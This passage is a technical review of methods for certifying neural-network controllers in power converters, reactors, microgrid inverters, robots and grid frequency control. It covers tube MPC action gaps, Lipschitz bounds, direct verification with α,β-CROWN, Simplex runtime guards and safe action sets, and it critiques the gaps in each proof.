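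Once the gap is known, the proof for the tube network is short. Let g = u₂ − u₁. Under the network, the next state is Ax + B(u₁ + g), which is what the certified controller would produce if the disturbance w were equal to g. Since |g| never exceeds 0.073, the tube theorem covers this disturbance. The proof applies from every state in which tube MPC can find a plan, and it doesn't require calculating step by step where the network might take the plant.

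On a workstation running 32 threads, the search time grew exponentially with the number of layers and of neurons per layer, and it also rose with the number of steps planned ahead. The surrogate can make the search larger too. With six limits on each of 20 steps, the tube controller adds about 120 either-or choices, compared with 100 for the network's hidden layers. A linear surrogate such as −0.5x would add none. The number of state variables does not directly affect the count. Schwan and colleagues call the times manageable and note that an earlier statistical check on a problem of similar size took roughly 500 hours to reach a probability of 99%.

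### One allowance for two errors

Engineers normally use w, and its allowance of 0.1, to account for the ripple in current and voltage as the supply goes on and off. The plant model leaves out this ripple because it smooths over the switching. Schwan and colleagues state that they use w for the network's error instead.

A real converter has both the gap g and a switching distortion s, so the plant effectively receives u₁ + g + s, and the theorem applies only if |g + s| ≤ 0.1. The two errors can add up, as in the scalar example, so a gap of 0.073 leaves 0.027 for the distortion. If the distortion reaches 0.1, the total can reach 0.173, and the proof no longer applies. The converter might still work well, because the largest gap and the largest distortion would have to coincide repeatedly to do much harm.

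The designer could build a tube for disturbances of 0.173. This changes the certified controller, so the designer has to retrain the network to match it and use the solver to recompute the gap, which may be larger. A wider tube also tightens the planning limits and excludes some starting states. Training a more accurate network is probably better, since any reduction in the gap leaves that much more room for real disturbances. The solver can also bound positive and negative errors separately, which helps if the network errs mostly in one direction.

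An allowance for errors in the controller's action doesn't automatically cover disturbances of similar size that reach the plant by another route. An error w in the duty cycle shifts the current and the voltage in a fixed proportion, given by B. A sudden extra load pulls down the voltage with little immediate effect on the current, and no value of w reproduces that.

The hardware test does not fill this gap, because the network on the chip was the copy of ordinary MPC and the published test shows just one start-up. In that start-up, the converter settled within 2.33 milliseconds and stayed within its limits.

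### Nonlinear plants

The search relies on a linear plant model, but a linear model is inadequate for many plants. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) address nonlinear plants. They also treat the network's error as a bounded disturbance, but choose the bound first, design the MPC controller to withstand it, and then train a network whose error stays within it.

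Without an exact search, they need another way to control the error between training points. They use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let L₁ be the constant for the MPC controller and L₂ the constant for the network. If the network's error is at most e₀ at every training state, and the nearest training state is at distance r, then the error at any other state is at most

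e₀ + (L₁ + L₂)r.

Their main example is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. The controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per litre, and the permitted error is 0.05. With e₀ = 0.01, L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5, every state in the operating region must lie within 0.006 of a training state, which required 6,417,883 training states. Halving the distance would multiply that number by about 16, and each additional state variable would multiply it again. The network is small, with three layers of 32 neurons, and computes an action about 35 times as fast as MPC. In 100 simulated runs, it broke no limits, and its largest error was 0.00086.

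Alsmeier and colleagues allow separately for the network's error and for real disturbances. The permitted network error of 0.05 in the feed changes the next state by at most 0.0025, and they add 0.001 for real disturbances, so the MPC controller must withstand a total of 0.0035. The permitted network error accounts for 71% of that total, although the largest error in the simulations was less than a fiftieth of the 0.05 limit.

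In their second example, a drone moving up and down, the network is allowed a thrust error of up to 3 newtons, and the effects of this error accumulate over a 30-step plan. By the end of the plan, the tightened limits cut the usable range of altitude by 31% and of velocity by 37%. The network's allowance causes more than 99% of this tightening, and real disturbances cause the rest. A tube might slow this accumulation, because its correction can shrink errors along the way, but Alsmeier and colleagues point out that adding a correction does not guarantee this.

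### Where the guarantee becomes probabilistic

For a nonlinear plant, a small change of state can make the best plan switch abruptly, for example from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. No Lipschitz constant holds across such a jump. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that the states where the controller jumps have no volume, just as a line has no area. They also assume random noise with a continuous distribution, so the chance of landing on one of these states is zero. Their theorem therefore guarantees safety "almost surely", or with probability one.

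That qualification is mild, but a related condition is harder to meet. For any state near a jump, the theorem needs a sufficiently close training state on the same side. The set of states near a jump has nonzero volume, and spacing the training states evenly does not ensure that each state in this set has a suitable neighbour. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the result conditional on such neighbours existing.

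The value of L₁ is also an estimate, based on the controller's slope at 10,000 points, and the slope may be steeper between them. The estimate can be somewhat too low because the trained network was more accurate than the design required. With the network's actual training error of 0.0014, the bound of 0.05 would still hold if L₁ were 4.59, which is 45% above the estimate. A safety case would need evidence that the true constant is no larger than 4.59.

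Guarantees rely more on probability when the controller cannot measure the whole state. Xie and colleagues observe that the deterministic guarantees in this line of work require full knowledge of the state. Their own network receives only the plant's measured outputs, and they assess it probabilistically, using repeated closed-loop runs. Many industrial controllers also cannot measure the full state, so a proved action gap may be available for fewer installations than the theory implies.

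### Verifying the network directly

A network's resemblance to a certified controller matters only if it serves another goal. If that goal is safety, a verifier can check the network together with the plant, so a surrogate may seem unnecessary.

The converter results give this view some support. The copy of ordinary MPC had an action gap of 0.24, more than twice the tube controller's limit, yet Schwan and colleagues proved it stable. They used the cost of the MPC plan as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step, and used a solver to check that it did. On larger networks, this check was faster than finding the action gap.

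In a second test, the controller pushes a mass along a line. An earlier method, which relies on the action gap and a Lipschitz constant, could prove convergence to the target only if the gap was below 0.001, and none of the networks had a gap that small. The direct check succeeded even for very small networks.

However, the direct check used a model with no disturbances, whereas the gap proof left a margin of at least 0.027 for them. For the converter, the check also gave only an outer approximation of the stable region, which contains all the states covered by the proof but may contain others, so an operator cannot use it as a list of safe starting states. The check did not need the action gap, but it still depended on a conventional design because its Lyapunov function came from the MPC controller.

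General-purpose verifiers do not need an MPC controller at all. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply one of the leading tools, α,β-CROWN, to control. The user combines the network, the plant model and a candidate Lyapunov function or barrier certificate into one function F, and the tool tries to prove that F is positive throughout a box of states. It works in stages:

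1. It searches for a counterexample by following the slope of F downhill from many starting points.
2. If it finds none, it replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear upper and lower bound, and combines these into a linear lower bound on F.
3. If that bound is not positive everywhere, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts.

Splitting helps because linear bounds are more accurate on small boxes. For a ReLU with an input a between −1 and 1, the upper bound is the line (a + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at a = 0, where the true output is 0. If the interval is split at 0, the ReLU is linear on each half and the bound is exact. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the tool runs out of time before proving or refuting the property, it returns "unknown".

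Disturbances enter as additional inputs. Let V be the Lyapunov function and ρ the level it must not exceed. The verifier checks that V falls by at least a fraction κ at each step, apart from any increase due to the disturbance, and the user supplies a limit ν on that increase. At the boundary, V falls by at least κρ and rises by at most ν, so the state stays inside if ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, disturbances may add up to 0.1 per step. This whole allowance is available for real disturbances because the system being verified includes the network. But ν is still an assumption about the physical world, and a direct proof depends on it as much as a surrogate's proof does.

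The main limitation is the number of state variables in the plant. The tutorial's code examples have one or two. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables and 10 billion for ten, though the tool splits only where necessary. Training the network with verification in mind can also speed up verification. Li and colleagues report that a quadrotor controller trained with the verifier's bounds was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

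Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, used similar bounds to train and certify a network for a quadrotor with 10 state variables in under 10 minutes. Their certificate shows that the system is contracting, meaning roughly that any two trajectories get closer together. Certifying a given region takes 2¹⁰ (1,024) matrix checks, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for a simpler method. The number of checks still doubles with each state variable, so 30 variables would need about a billion. Their definition also doesn't require the region to be invariant, so a safety case would need a separate argument that the quadrotor stays inside it.

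### When a surrogate still helps

For a small plant and a network with a few hundred neurons, direct verification is now the better choice if it succeeds. It accepts safe networks even when they behave differently from the certified controller, and it keeps the full disturbance allowance for real disturbances.

With a large network, the benefit of a surrogate depends on how engineers use it. An exact search for the action gap also fails on large networks, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The method of Alsmeier and colleagues avoids this search because it needs only the error at the training states and a Lipschitz constant, which software can bound by multiplying one number per layer. In a deep network, this product can be far too large unless training keeps it down, as theirs does. If neither method gives a useful bound, engineers can still use a runtime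 guard.

A surrogate also helps when the network is retrained often. After each update, a direct verifier has to recheck the whole closed loop, and the old Lyapunov function may not work for the new network. With a surrogate, the certified controller and its proof stay the same, and engineers only have to show that the gap between the new network and the certified controller is within the allowance. In the reactor example, any new network is acceptable if its error at the training states is at most 0.01 and its Lipschitz constant is at most 3.5, subject to the same conditions on the MPC controller. At 0.59 milliseconds per action, running a network on all 6.4 million training states takes about an hour on the laptop used in the study.

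An assessor who cannot see the network's weights cannot run either α,β-CROWN or the mixed-integer search. The assessor could still submit the training states to the network and measure its errors there, but bounding the errors between those states requires the Lipschitz constant, which the assessor would have to take on trust. The vendor could run the verifier and disclose only the result, but the assessor would then also have to confirm that the verified network is the one in service. A guard avoids both problems because its proof depends only on code the assessor can inspect.

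## A microgrid inverter with a conventional fallback controller

A runtime guard needs a verified surrogate to fall back on, and power engineers often already have a candidate in service. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) proved the ordinary controller of a solar inverter safe and used it to back up a neural network. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current. This inverter is part of a microgrid, a small network of generators and loads that can run connected to the main grid or on its own ("islanded"). An islanded microgrid has to keep its own voltage and frequency stable.

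To be safe, the inverter's voltage must stay within 3% of 480 volts (465.6 to 494.4 volts). The system uses a Simplex architecture, in which a decision module tests each of the network's actions.

### Droop control

The conventional controller uses a rule called droop control, which lowers the voltage as the inverter supplies more reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between the supply and equipment such as motors without doing any net work, but it has a strong effect on voltage. If v is the voltage, Q the reactive power, and v* and Q* their set-points, the voltage changes at the rate

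dv/dt = v* − v + k(Q* − Q),

where k is a fixed coefficient. The voltage settles where this rate is zero, at v* + k(Q* − Q). Suppose k is 0.5 volts per kilovar, the usual unit of reactive power. An inverter that supplies 10 kilovars more than its set-point then settles at 475 volts, and one that supplies 28.8 kilovars more settles exactly at the lower limit. The drop in voltage shifts some of the demand to neighbouring inverters, so several of them can share a load without communicating.

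The rule is about as simple as −0.5x, but the power flowing between inverters depends on products and trigonometric functions of the state. Damare and colleagues rewrote the equations in coordinates that rotate with the alternating current, which turns them into polynomials without approximation. A solver could then find a barrier certificate h, which here is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, the reverse of the convention for B. The solver starts from a small region that the microgrid never leaves under the droop controller and enlarges it step by step within the voltage limits. For a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery, h has 92 terms.

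### Turning the certificate into a switching test

At every step, the decision module has to determine whether h will still be positive after the network's action has acted on the plant for one step of length η. An earlier Simplex design computed the whole set of states the plant could reach during the step, which is slow. Damare and colleagues instead use a Taylor expansion, which predicts the future value of a function from its present value and its derivatives:

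ĥ = h + h₁η + h₂η²/2 + … + hₙηⁿ/n!

Here hᵢ is the i-th time derivative of h under the proposed action, which follows from the plant model. Stopping at the n-th term leaves an error of at most

R = max |hₙ₊₁| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

The maximum is over a box of admissible states, which sets a lower and an upper bound on each state variable. The droop controller takes over if either of two conditions holds:

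1. ĥ − R is zero or less.
2. The state is so close to the edge of the box that it could leave within one step.

The second condition is necessary because R bounds the error only while the state is inside the box.

A plant with one state variable shows how this works. Let x change at a rate equal to the action u, and let h = 1 − x², so that the safe states lie between −1 and 1. The first derivative of h is −2xu and the second is −2u². With n = 1, ĥ = 1 − x² − 2xuη and R = u²η², which gives

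ĥ − R = 1 − (x + uη)².

Since x + uη is the state at the end of the step, the test is exact in this case. With η = 0.1 and u = 0.5, the result is 0.0975 at x = 0.9, so the action passes. At x = 0.96 the result is −0.0201, so the fallback takes over. The microgrid version uses n = 4 and many more terms, but the decision module still only evaluates polynomials.

The published proof has a gap because it treats ĥ − R as a lower bound on h throughout the step, although the formula estimates h only at the end. For example, suppose h = 0.1 − t + t², where t is the fraction of the step that has passed. Then h is 0.1 at both ends of the step and −0.15 in the middle. A fourth-degree expansion reproduces h exactly, so the first condition does not trigger a switch. For a limit on a single variable, such as voltage, the second condition fixes this if the box ends at the voltage limits.

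I worry more about how the researchers computed R. They used fmincon, a MATLAB function that searches from a starting point and can stop at a local maximum. If it misses the true maximum, R is too small and the test can pass an unsafe action. A certifier should ask for a method that never underestimates the maximum, such as interval arithmetic.

The test for returning control to the network can be less rigorous, because the switching test applies again as soon as the network resumes. The droop controller returns control when h is large enough to stay positive for m more steps at its current rate of change and the state is far enough from the edge of the box. With m set to 2, 3 or 4, the droop controller kept control for an average of 8, 13 or 18 steps, respectively.

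### Results on a grid simulator

Damare and colleagues tested the design on RTDS, an industry-standard simulator that models power systems in real time. The simulator and the controllers advanced in steps of 3.2 milliseconds.

To measure how late the switch comes, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller whose constant output pushed the voltage up until it broke the limit. Over 100 runs with the microgrid connected to the main grid, the droop controller took over after 127.4 steps on average, at 492.1 volts. Without the droop controller, the voltage passed 494.4 volts after 130.2 steps. The average margin was 2.8 steps, or 9 milliseconds. A second certificate, a small neural network that a solver had verified, left an average margin of 2.1 steps. These results support the claim that the test does not intervene too early.

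The next comparison measured how long the network and the droop controller each took to bring the voltage within 1 volt of its reference, starting from the same 100 states. The last column of the table shows, for the droop controller, how much the simulator's voltage differed from the voltage given by the equations used in the proof.

| Microgrid | Terms in certificate | Settling time, network | Settling time, droop | Largest difference between simulator and equations |
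|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-connected, solar only | 41 | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.38 V |
| Islanded, solar and diesel | 67 | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.49 V |
| Islanded, solar, diesel and battery | 92 | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 1.40 V |

The conference version of the paper gives 84.3 milliseconds for the network in the last configuration, still 27% faster than the droop controller. The network then held the voltage closer to its reference, with an average deviation of 0.17 volts compared with 0.58 for the droop controller. The switching test never triggered the fallback in these runs, so the figures are for the network alone. When the researchers manipulated the network's inputs to provoke unsafe actions, the fallback kept the voltage within its limits.

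The network settles only about 31 milliseconds faster than the droop controller, less than two cycles of a 60 Hz supply, and the droop controller also settled in every run, so an operator might reasonably question whether the network is worth having. If only the voltage limit matters, the droop controller alone is much easier to certify. The guard does make it easier to keep improving the network. Damare and colleagues retrained the network while the droop controller was running the inverter, which shortened the network's settling time from 81.1 to 70.2 milliseconds and required no new proof.

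### Disturbances, batteries and delay

The plant model has no disturbance term. Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty to future work, whereas some proofs for grid frequency already include a bounded power imbalance. As in the scalar example, a guard that ignores disturbances in its prediction lets the state come so close to the limit that even a tiny disturbance can push it past.

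On average, the microgrid switched to the fallback controller when the voltage was 2.3 volts below the limit. If a large load disconnected at that moment and raised the voltage by another 0.5%, the voltage would immediately exceed the limit. The model contains no loads, and the tests imitated them by changing the power set-points. The simulator includes noise on the transmission lines, which accounts for part of the differences in the table. In the grid-connected microgrid, where the researchers measured the switching margin, the largest difference was well below 2.3 volts. In the islanded microgrid with all three sources, the largest difference was 1.40 volts, but the researchers published no switching margin for that configuration.

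Some disturbances change the system's equations. A battery follows one set of equations when charging and another when discharging, and the 2022 proof covers only periods when the battery stays in one mode. Losing a generator also changes the equations. After the voltage had settled, the researchers disconnected the diesel generator in one test and both the generator and the battery in another. The network kept the voltage within 1 volt of its reference both times. These tests show that the network coped with the losses, but they do not establish that the droop controller could have taken over safely, because each configuration has its own certificate.

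The proof also assumes that the state is known exactly. The decision module needs ten measured or computed quantities, including the two currents that are also inputs to the network and the droop controller. One faulty current sensor could therefore give all three a wrong input. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a position paper, argues that the safety case for any Simplex arrangement must analyse shared sensors, power supplies, communication and timing, and must show that the decision module detects hazards early enough.

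The effect of delay depends on whether the actions or the measurements arrive late. The network ran on a computer outside the university campus, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, so every action arrived one step late. This may have reduced performance somewhat, but it did not weaken the guard, because the decision module ran inside the simulator and tested each action against the current state as the action arrived. If the measurements were late, the test would use an old state. Just before a violation, the voltage was rising by about 0.8 volts per step, so a reading two steps old would be wrong by about 1.6 volts, most of the 2.3-volt margin.

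The usable margin may be shorter than 9 milliseconds. That figure measures the time until the voltage crosses the limit, but the droop controller may lose the ability to prevent this some time earlier. The figure is also an average, and a safety case must use the shortest margin.

The group's follow-up, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), addresses two of the omissions. It covers plants that alternate between sets of equations, as a battery does, and it allows approximate equations if they come with an error bound. In principle, that bound can also serve as a disturbance set. The switch to the fallback controller still comes only a few steps before a violation.

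### Several fallbacks, and safe regions assembled during operation

A guard with a single fallback and a fixed safe region tends to be cautious, because the region has to suit every condition the plant may meet. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) uses several fallbacks and adapts the region to current conditions. In the paper, the plant is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Each fallback steers towards a point further along the path, with its own speed and look-ahead distance.

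Before deployment, they divide the possible curvatures of the path into narrow ranges. For each range and each fallback, software computes the states from which the robot is certain to recover without straying more than 1 metre. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. During operation, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the states that are safe for every range that curvature may fall in. It therefore no longer has to allow for sharp bends when the path curves gently. An action passes if the predicted state is one of these for at least one fallback.

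In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs, even though the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. With two fallbacks, the robot could stray slightly farther before one took over, an average of 0.44 metres compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for each fallback alone.

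The physical robot did much worse. With a one-step prediction, every configuration broke the limit, with deviations of up to 11.44 metres. With a ten-step prediction, the single fallbacks had no violations in 86 interventions, but the pair had three in 43. In the trace that Jäger and colleagues examined, the violations happened when the faster fallback took over during a recovery. Only a prediction of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept all configurations safe. Jäger and colleagues found this number by trial, not from the proof, and they suggest adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the verified model so that future designs don't need this tuning. With a 12-step prediction, the guard also kept a neural network within 0.42 metres of the path in three runs on an urban track.

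Choosing among fallbacks takes computing time, and an inverter has less of it than a robot. The robot's decision module needed 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Both times are small next to the robot's 50-millisecond step, but the worst case would overrun the inverter's 3.2-millisecond step. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes a separate fallback for each of several sampling periods and a rule that picks one according to the state, within a limit on resources. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, so even the fallback can be a neural network. Jäger and colleagues warn that on-demand proofs of this kind can fail to finish in time on small computers.

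Damare and colleagues report no trial on a physical inverter to compare with the robot's hardware result. The 2025 results come from the same simulator, though the researchers used a complex model of a real microgrid. A hardware trial would show whether a one-step test is enough on an inverter or whether the test needs a longer prediction, as it did on the robot.

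## Frequency control under a bounded power imbalance

The plant model in the inverter proof omitted disturbances. A proof about the frequency of a whole grid must include them, because frequency control exists to handle a disturbance, the mismatch between the power generators supply and the power loads draw. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) included a bounded mismatch in the plant model and built a neural network whose every possible output is safe as long as the mismatch stays within that bound.

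### Frequency, inertia and the swing equation

Synchronous generators, the large rotating machines in conventional power stations, turn in step with the grid's alternating current, which has a frequency of 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America. If loads draw more power than the turbines supply, the rotors make up the difference from their kinetic energy and slow down. Frequency therefore indicates the balance of supply and demand, and operators generally keep it within a tenth of a hertz of its nominal value.

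Inertia determines how fast the frequency changes. Engineers express it as the number of seconds, H, for which a rotor's stored energy could supply the generator's rated power. If a 60 Hz grid suddenly loses a tenth of its supply, the frequency initially falls at 60 × 0.1/(2H) hertz per second, which is 0.6 for H = 5 and 3 for H = 1. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters and ordinarily add no inertia, so replacing synchronous generators with them makes the same imbalance more dangerous. But an inverter can respond to a change in frequency in almost any way within its power limits, whereas a conventional generator's response is roughly proportional to the change. Most inverters still use a proportional rule because nonlinear rules are difficult to design, and a learned controller could provide a nonlinear one.

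The standard plant model is the swing equation. In linear form, for generator i, it is

dδᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = −Dᵢωᵢ − Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ(δᵢ − δⱼ) + Σₖ bᵢₖuₖ − Σₗ eᵢₗdₗ

Here δ is the rotor's angle, ω the deviation of its frequency from nominal, and M its inertia. The four terms on the right are damping, the power exchanged with other generators, the power from controllable inverters, and the disturbances. The exchange term pulls the rotors back into step. In reality, the power through a line depends on the sine of the angle between its ends, so each added degree of separation increases the power by less, and past 90° it reduces the power. Generators can then fall out of step, or lose synchrony. The linear version replaces the sine curve with its tangent at the operating point.

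### From a polytope to a set of safe actions

In steps of 0.05 seconds, the model becomes

x' = Ax + Bu + Ed,

where x holds all the angles and frequency deviations. The surrogate is a linear controller u = Kx, with K a fixed table of numbers. Its invariant set S is a polytope, a region with flat faces, which plays the part of the interval from −1 to 1 in the scalar example. A solver chooses K and S together, looking for the largest S that meets three conditions:

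1. S is invariant under Kx for the whole disturbance set.
2. Every state in S respects the operator's limits on angle and frequency.
3. For every state in S, the action Kx is within the inverters' power limits.

A controller chosen to make S large may be expensive to run, and many other controllers would also keep the state inside S. Tabas and Zhang define the safe action set at x as the actions within the power limits that keep the next state in S under every permitted disturbance. A controller that always picks from this set is safe, by the same step-by-step argument as before. In the scalar example, the safe actions are those with |x + u| ≤ 0.8, which is the condition the runtime guard checks. When S is a polytope, each face gives one inequality. The worst disturbance for each face is the same for every state and action, so software can compute its effect in advance, leaving an inequality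 that is linear in u.

Instead of adding a guard, Tabas and Zhang use a formula, the gauge map, that converts every possible output of the network into a safe action:

1. The network produces v, a list with one number between −1 and 1 for each inverter.
2. The controller shifts the safe action set so that the surrogate's action Kx sits at the origin.
3. It keeps the direction of v but rescales its length, so that a v on the edge of its box lands on the edge of the shifted set, and a v halfway to the edge lands halfway.
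4. It adds Kx back.

If the shifted set is all w with Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ for every face i, the rescaling factor is ‖v‖ / maxᵢ(Fᵢ·v/gᵢ), where ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value of any entry of v. In the scalar example at x = 0.6, the safe actions run from −1.4 to 0.2 and the surrogate's action is −0.3. An output of −1 becomes −1.4, an output of 0 becomes the surrogate's action, −0.3, and an output of 1 becomes 0.2. An output of 0.5 becomes −0.05, halfway between −0.3 and 0.2.

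Evaluating the formula only requires taking the maximum of a list, so the controller doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The formula is also differentiable, so training can account for the safety layer. The proof holds for any network weights, including the random ones at the start of training.

That generality means giving up the surrogate's extra margin, as it did for the guard. A designer could recover some of this margin by capping the network's output. If |v| never exceeds θ, the scalar system tolerates disturbances up to 0.5 − 0.3θ, or 0.35 for θ = 0.5. Tabas and Zhang mention only adjusting the network's last layer to favour the middle of the range, which does not bound the output.

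A disturbance larger than the assumed bound could push the system into a state where the formula no longer works, because the formula requires Kx to lie inside the safe action set. In the scalar example, this holds until |x| reaches 1.6, and beyond that the formula can return an action outside the set. The 2021 paper has no rule for this situation, so an operator would need to add one. The simplest would be to switch to the linear controller.

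### Nine buses

The test grid has nine buses (junctions where lines, generators or loads connect), three synchronous generators, three controllable inverters and three uncontrolled loads. Tabas and Zhang trained the network by reinforcement learning for 200 five-second episodes. The training objective penalised angle deviations, frequency deviations and use of the inverters.

The network and the linear controller have the same safety guarantee, but the network accumulated a lower cost from the same starting point under random loads. The comparison probably favors the network, because the solver chose K to make S large, not to keep the cost low. A linear controller tuned for cost might have reduced the difference, but with a smaller S. The paper shows the difference in a graph and gives no percentage.

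The second comparison was with a network of the same size and no safety layer, trained with a penalty for breaking the limits. The penalised network exceeded the angle limit of 0.1 radians (5.7°) early in training and eventually learned to stay within it, but exceeded it again in a later test. The network with the gauge map stayed within the limit throughout training and in the same test. Tabas and Zhang set the size of the penalty by hand. A penalty that is too small fails to keep the network within the limits, and one that is too large may keep training from converging.

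These loads were fairly gentle because each was a running average of random draws from the disturbance set, so it seldom came near the extremes. *Consensus-Based Set-Theoretic Control in Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2020), the forerunner of this work, used a harder test, in which an adversary with access to the state and the control action at one bus chose the loads to push that bus out of its limits of 10° and 0.6 Hz. Two conventional controllers failed from every starting point tried, while a controller restricted to safe actions never failed. One of the conventional controllers planned a single step ahead and required only that the next state, predicted without disturbances, be within the limits.

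For larger grids, where finding one polytope for the whole system takes too much computation, the 2020 paper also describes a method that uses a separate two-dimensional set for each bus and treats the neighbouring buses as additional bounded disturbances. This is cautious, since the neighbours will rarely all behave in the worst way at once, so the combined safe region is smaller than it could be.

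### What the disturbance set has to cover

Tabas and Zhang estimate the disturbance set from the capacity of the uncontrolled elements, so a 50-megawatt load can contribute at most 50 megawatts. In 2020 they explained that they preferred a bound to a probability distribution because fluctuations at different places are often correlated and do not follow simple distributions, while bounds can come from the physical system and from data. A capacity is a much firmer basis than a fitted bell curve, and an assessor can check it against equipment ratings.

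Deciding which elements to count as disturbances is harder. The nine-bus test includes only the three loads, not the loss of a generator, which would also change the coefficients M, K and b that are fixed in the proof. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in the grid's layout to future work.

The set must also absorb errors in the equations. Tabas and Zhang suggest adding "virtual disturbances" at every bus for this purpose, though the nine-bus test does not appear to include any. They name three kinds of error, and simple arithmetic shows that none of them is negligible:

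- **Parameter error.** If the true inertia is 20% below the assumed M, every imbalance accelerates the rotor 25% more than the model predicts. Inertia also changes whenever operators start or stop a synchronous generator.
- **Linearisation error.** Suppose two generators are normally 30° apart and each moves 0.1 radians away from the other. The linear model overstates the increase in power between them by about 7%.
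- **Simplified power flow.** The coefficients come from the "DC" power flow equations, which ignore losses and hold every voltage at a fixed value. If the voltage is 5% low at both ends of a line, the line carries about 10% less power at the same angle.

These errors grow with the state and the action, so the designer has to allow for the worst case anywhere in S. The larger allowance changes S, so the designer has to repeat the calculation, which may not succeed. If actions in the scalar example cannot exceed 0.5, no controller, learned or not, can counteract a steady disturbance of 0.6. Similarly, the available inverters may be unable to counteract a disturbance set that covers the full capacity of every load, plus the modelling errors. The designer will then be tempted to assume a smaller set, but real events have exceeded the sets that planners assumed.

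### Larger models, weaker guarantees

Research in 2026 has moved to larger and more realistic grid models, usually by giving up part of the proof. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw extra power from a microgrid's wind turbines when the frequency falls (*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*). Chertkov (2026) assessed simple generator controllers on transmission grids after a large load loss (*How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*). Malik (2026) studied line switching, which controls overloads rather than frequency (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*).

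| Study | Proved | Checked only by simulation | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamal and colleagues | Without disturbances, the microgrid returns to equilibrium | Frequency stays above 59.5 Hz | The proof uses a linear model with four state variables |
| Chertkov | No controller can cost less than a certain value, which simulation estimates | Line angles stay below 90° | No line losses, governors, protection or limits on stored energy; fixed voltages |
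| Malik | Nothing | Line loadings stay within limits | Prediction covers one step; the guard has an accurate simulator of the grid |

Like Tabas and Zhang, Kamal and colleagues aim to keep frequency within limits for every disturbance in a bounded set. They sampled many load changes and computed, for each one, the least wind-turbine support that would keep the frequency above the limit. The network then learned to reproduce these actions from the state of the microgrid, without the size of the load change as an input. Training also had to satisfy a Lyapunov condition, which they made tractable by using only the fact that each network unit's output stays within fixed multiples of its input. This reduces the condition to a matrix inequality that a solver can handle.

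A stable system can still dip below 59.5 Hz on its way back to equilibrium, so the stability proof does not show that the frequency stays above this limit. The evidence for that comes from a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. After a sudden imbalance of 0.75 megawatts, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the network and to about 59.5 Hz with it. On the reduced model, some runs went slightly below the limit. Small violations are to be expected, because the computed actions provide only the necessary support and any error in imitating them can push the frequency below the limit.

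Kamal and colleagues reply that such brief dips do not usually trigger the relays that disconnect customers, and that a designer could train the network with a stricter limit. To know how much stricter, the designer would need a bound on the imitation error, the kind of action gap that the power-converter study computed exactly. The researchers also fitted a linear controller to the same data, but it could not replace the network here because it failed to reproduce the computed actions across disturbances of different sizes.

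Chertkov models much larger load losses, 2,724.5 megawatts at one bus of a 39-bus system and 656.6 megawatts on a 118-bus system, because data centres can disconnect from the grid abruptly. The model keeps the sine in the swing equation and adds random noise at every bus. Chertkov then asks how much any other controller could improve on the existing one. The method gives the controller imaginary actuators wherever there is noise, and the lowest achievable cost in this enlarged problem can be computed by simulation. Extra actuators can never raise the lowest achievable cost, so the result is a lower bound on the cost for the real grid.

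On the 118-bus system with equal noise everywhere, a simple generator controller came within 2.8% of the best possible cost. With noise that varied from bus to bus, the certified gap was 39%. The gap fell to 1.2% when Chertkov reduced the penalty on control effort at the noisier generators, but this changes the problem, so it doesn't show that the original controller was nearly optimal. All three percentages are simulation estimates. Chertkov derives a statistically rigorous version of the lower bound on cost and finds it too weak to be useful.

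A nearly optimal controller can still be unsafe. Under the controller with the 2.8% gap, the angle across at least one line passed 90° in 29% of the simulated three-second runs, compared with 33% when the generators did not respond to the state. The grid was deliberately overstressed by scaling power flows up fourfold, so these rates are not forecasts for a real system, but they show why a regulator should not accept a cost certificate as a safety certificate. Chertkov distinguishes the two and labels the crossing probabilities as not certified. Because the noise has no upper limit, the state cannot be guaranteed to stay within any bounded set. A safety proof would have to bound the probability of leaving the safe region, using a variant of the barrier certificate that Chertkov describes but has not constructed for these grids.

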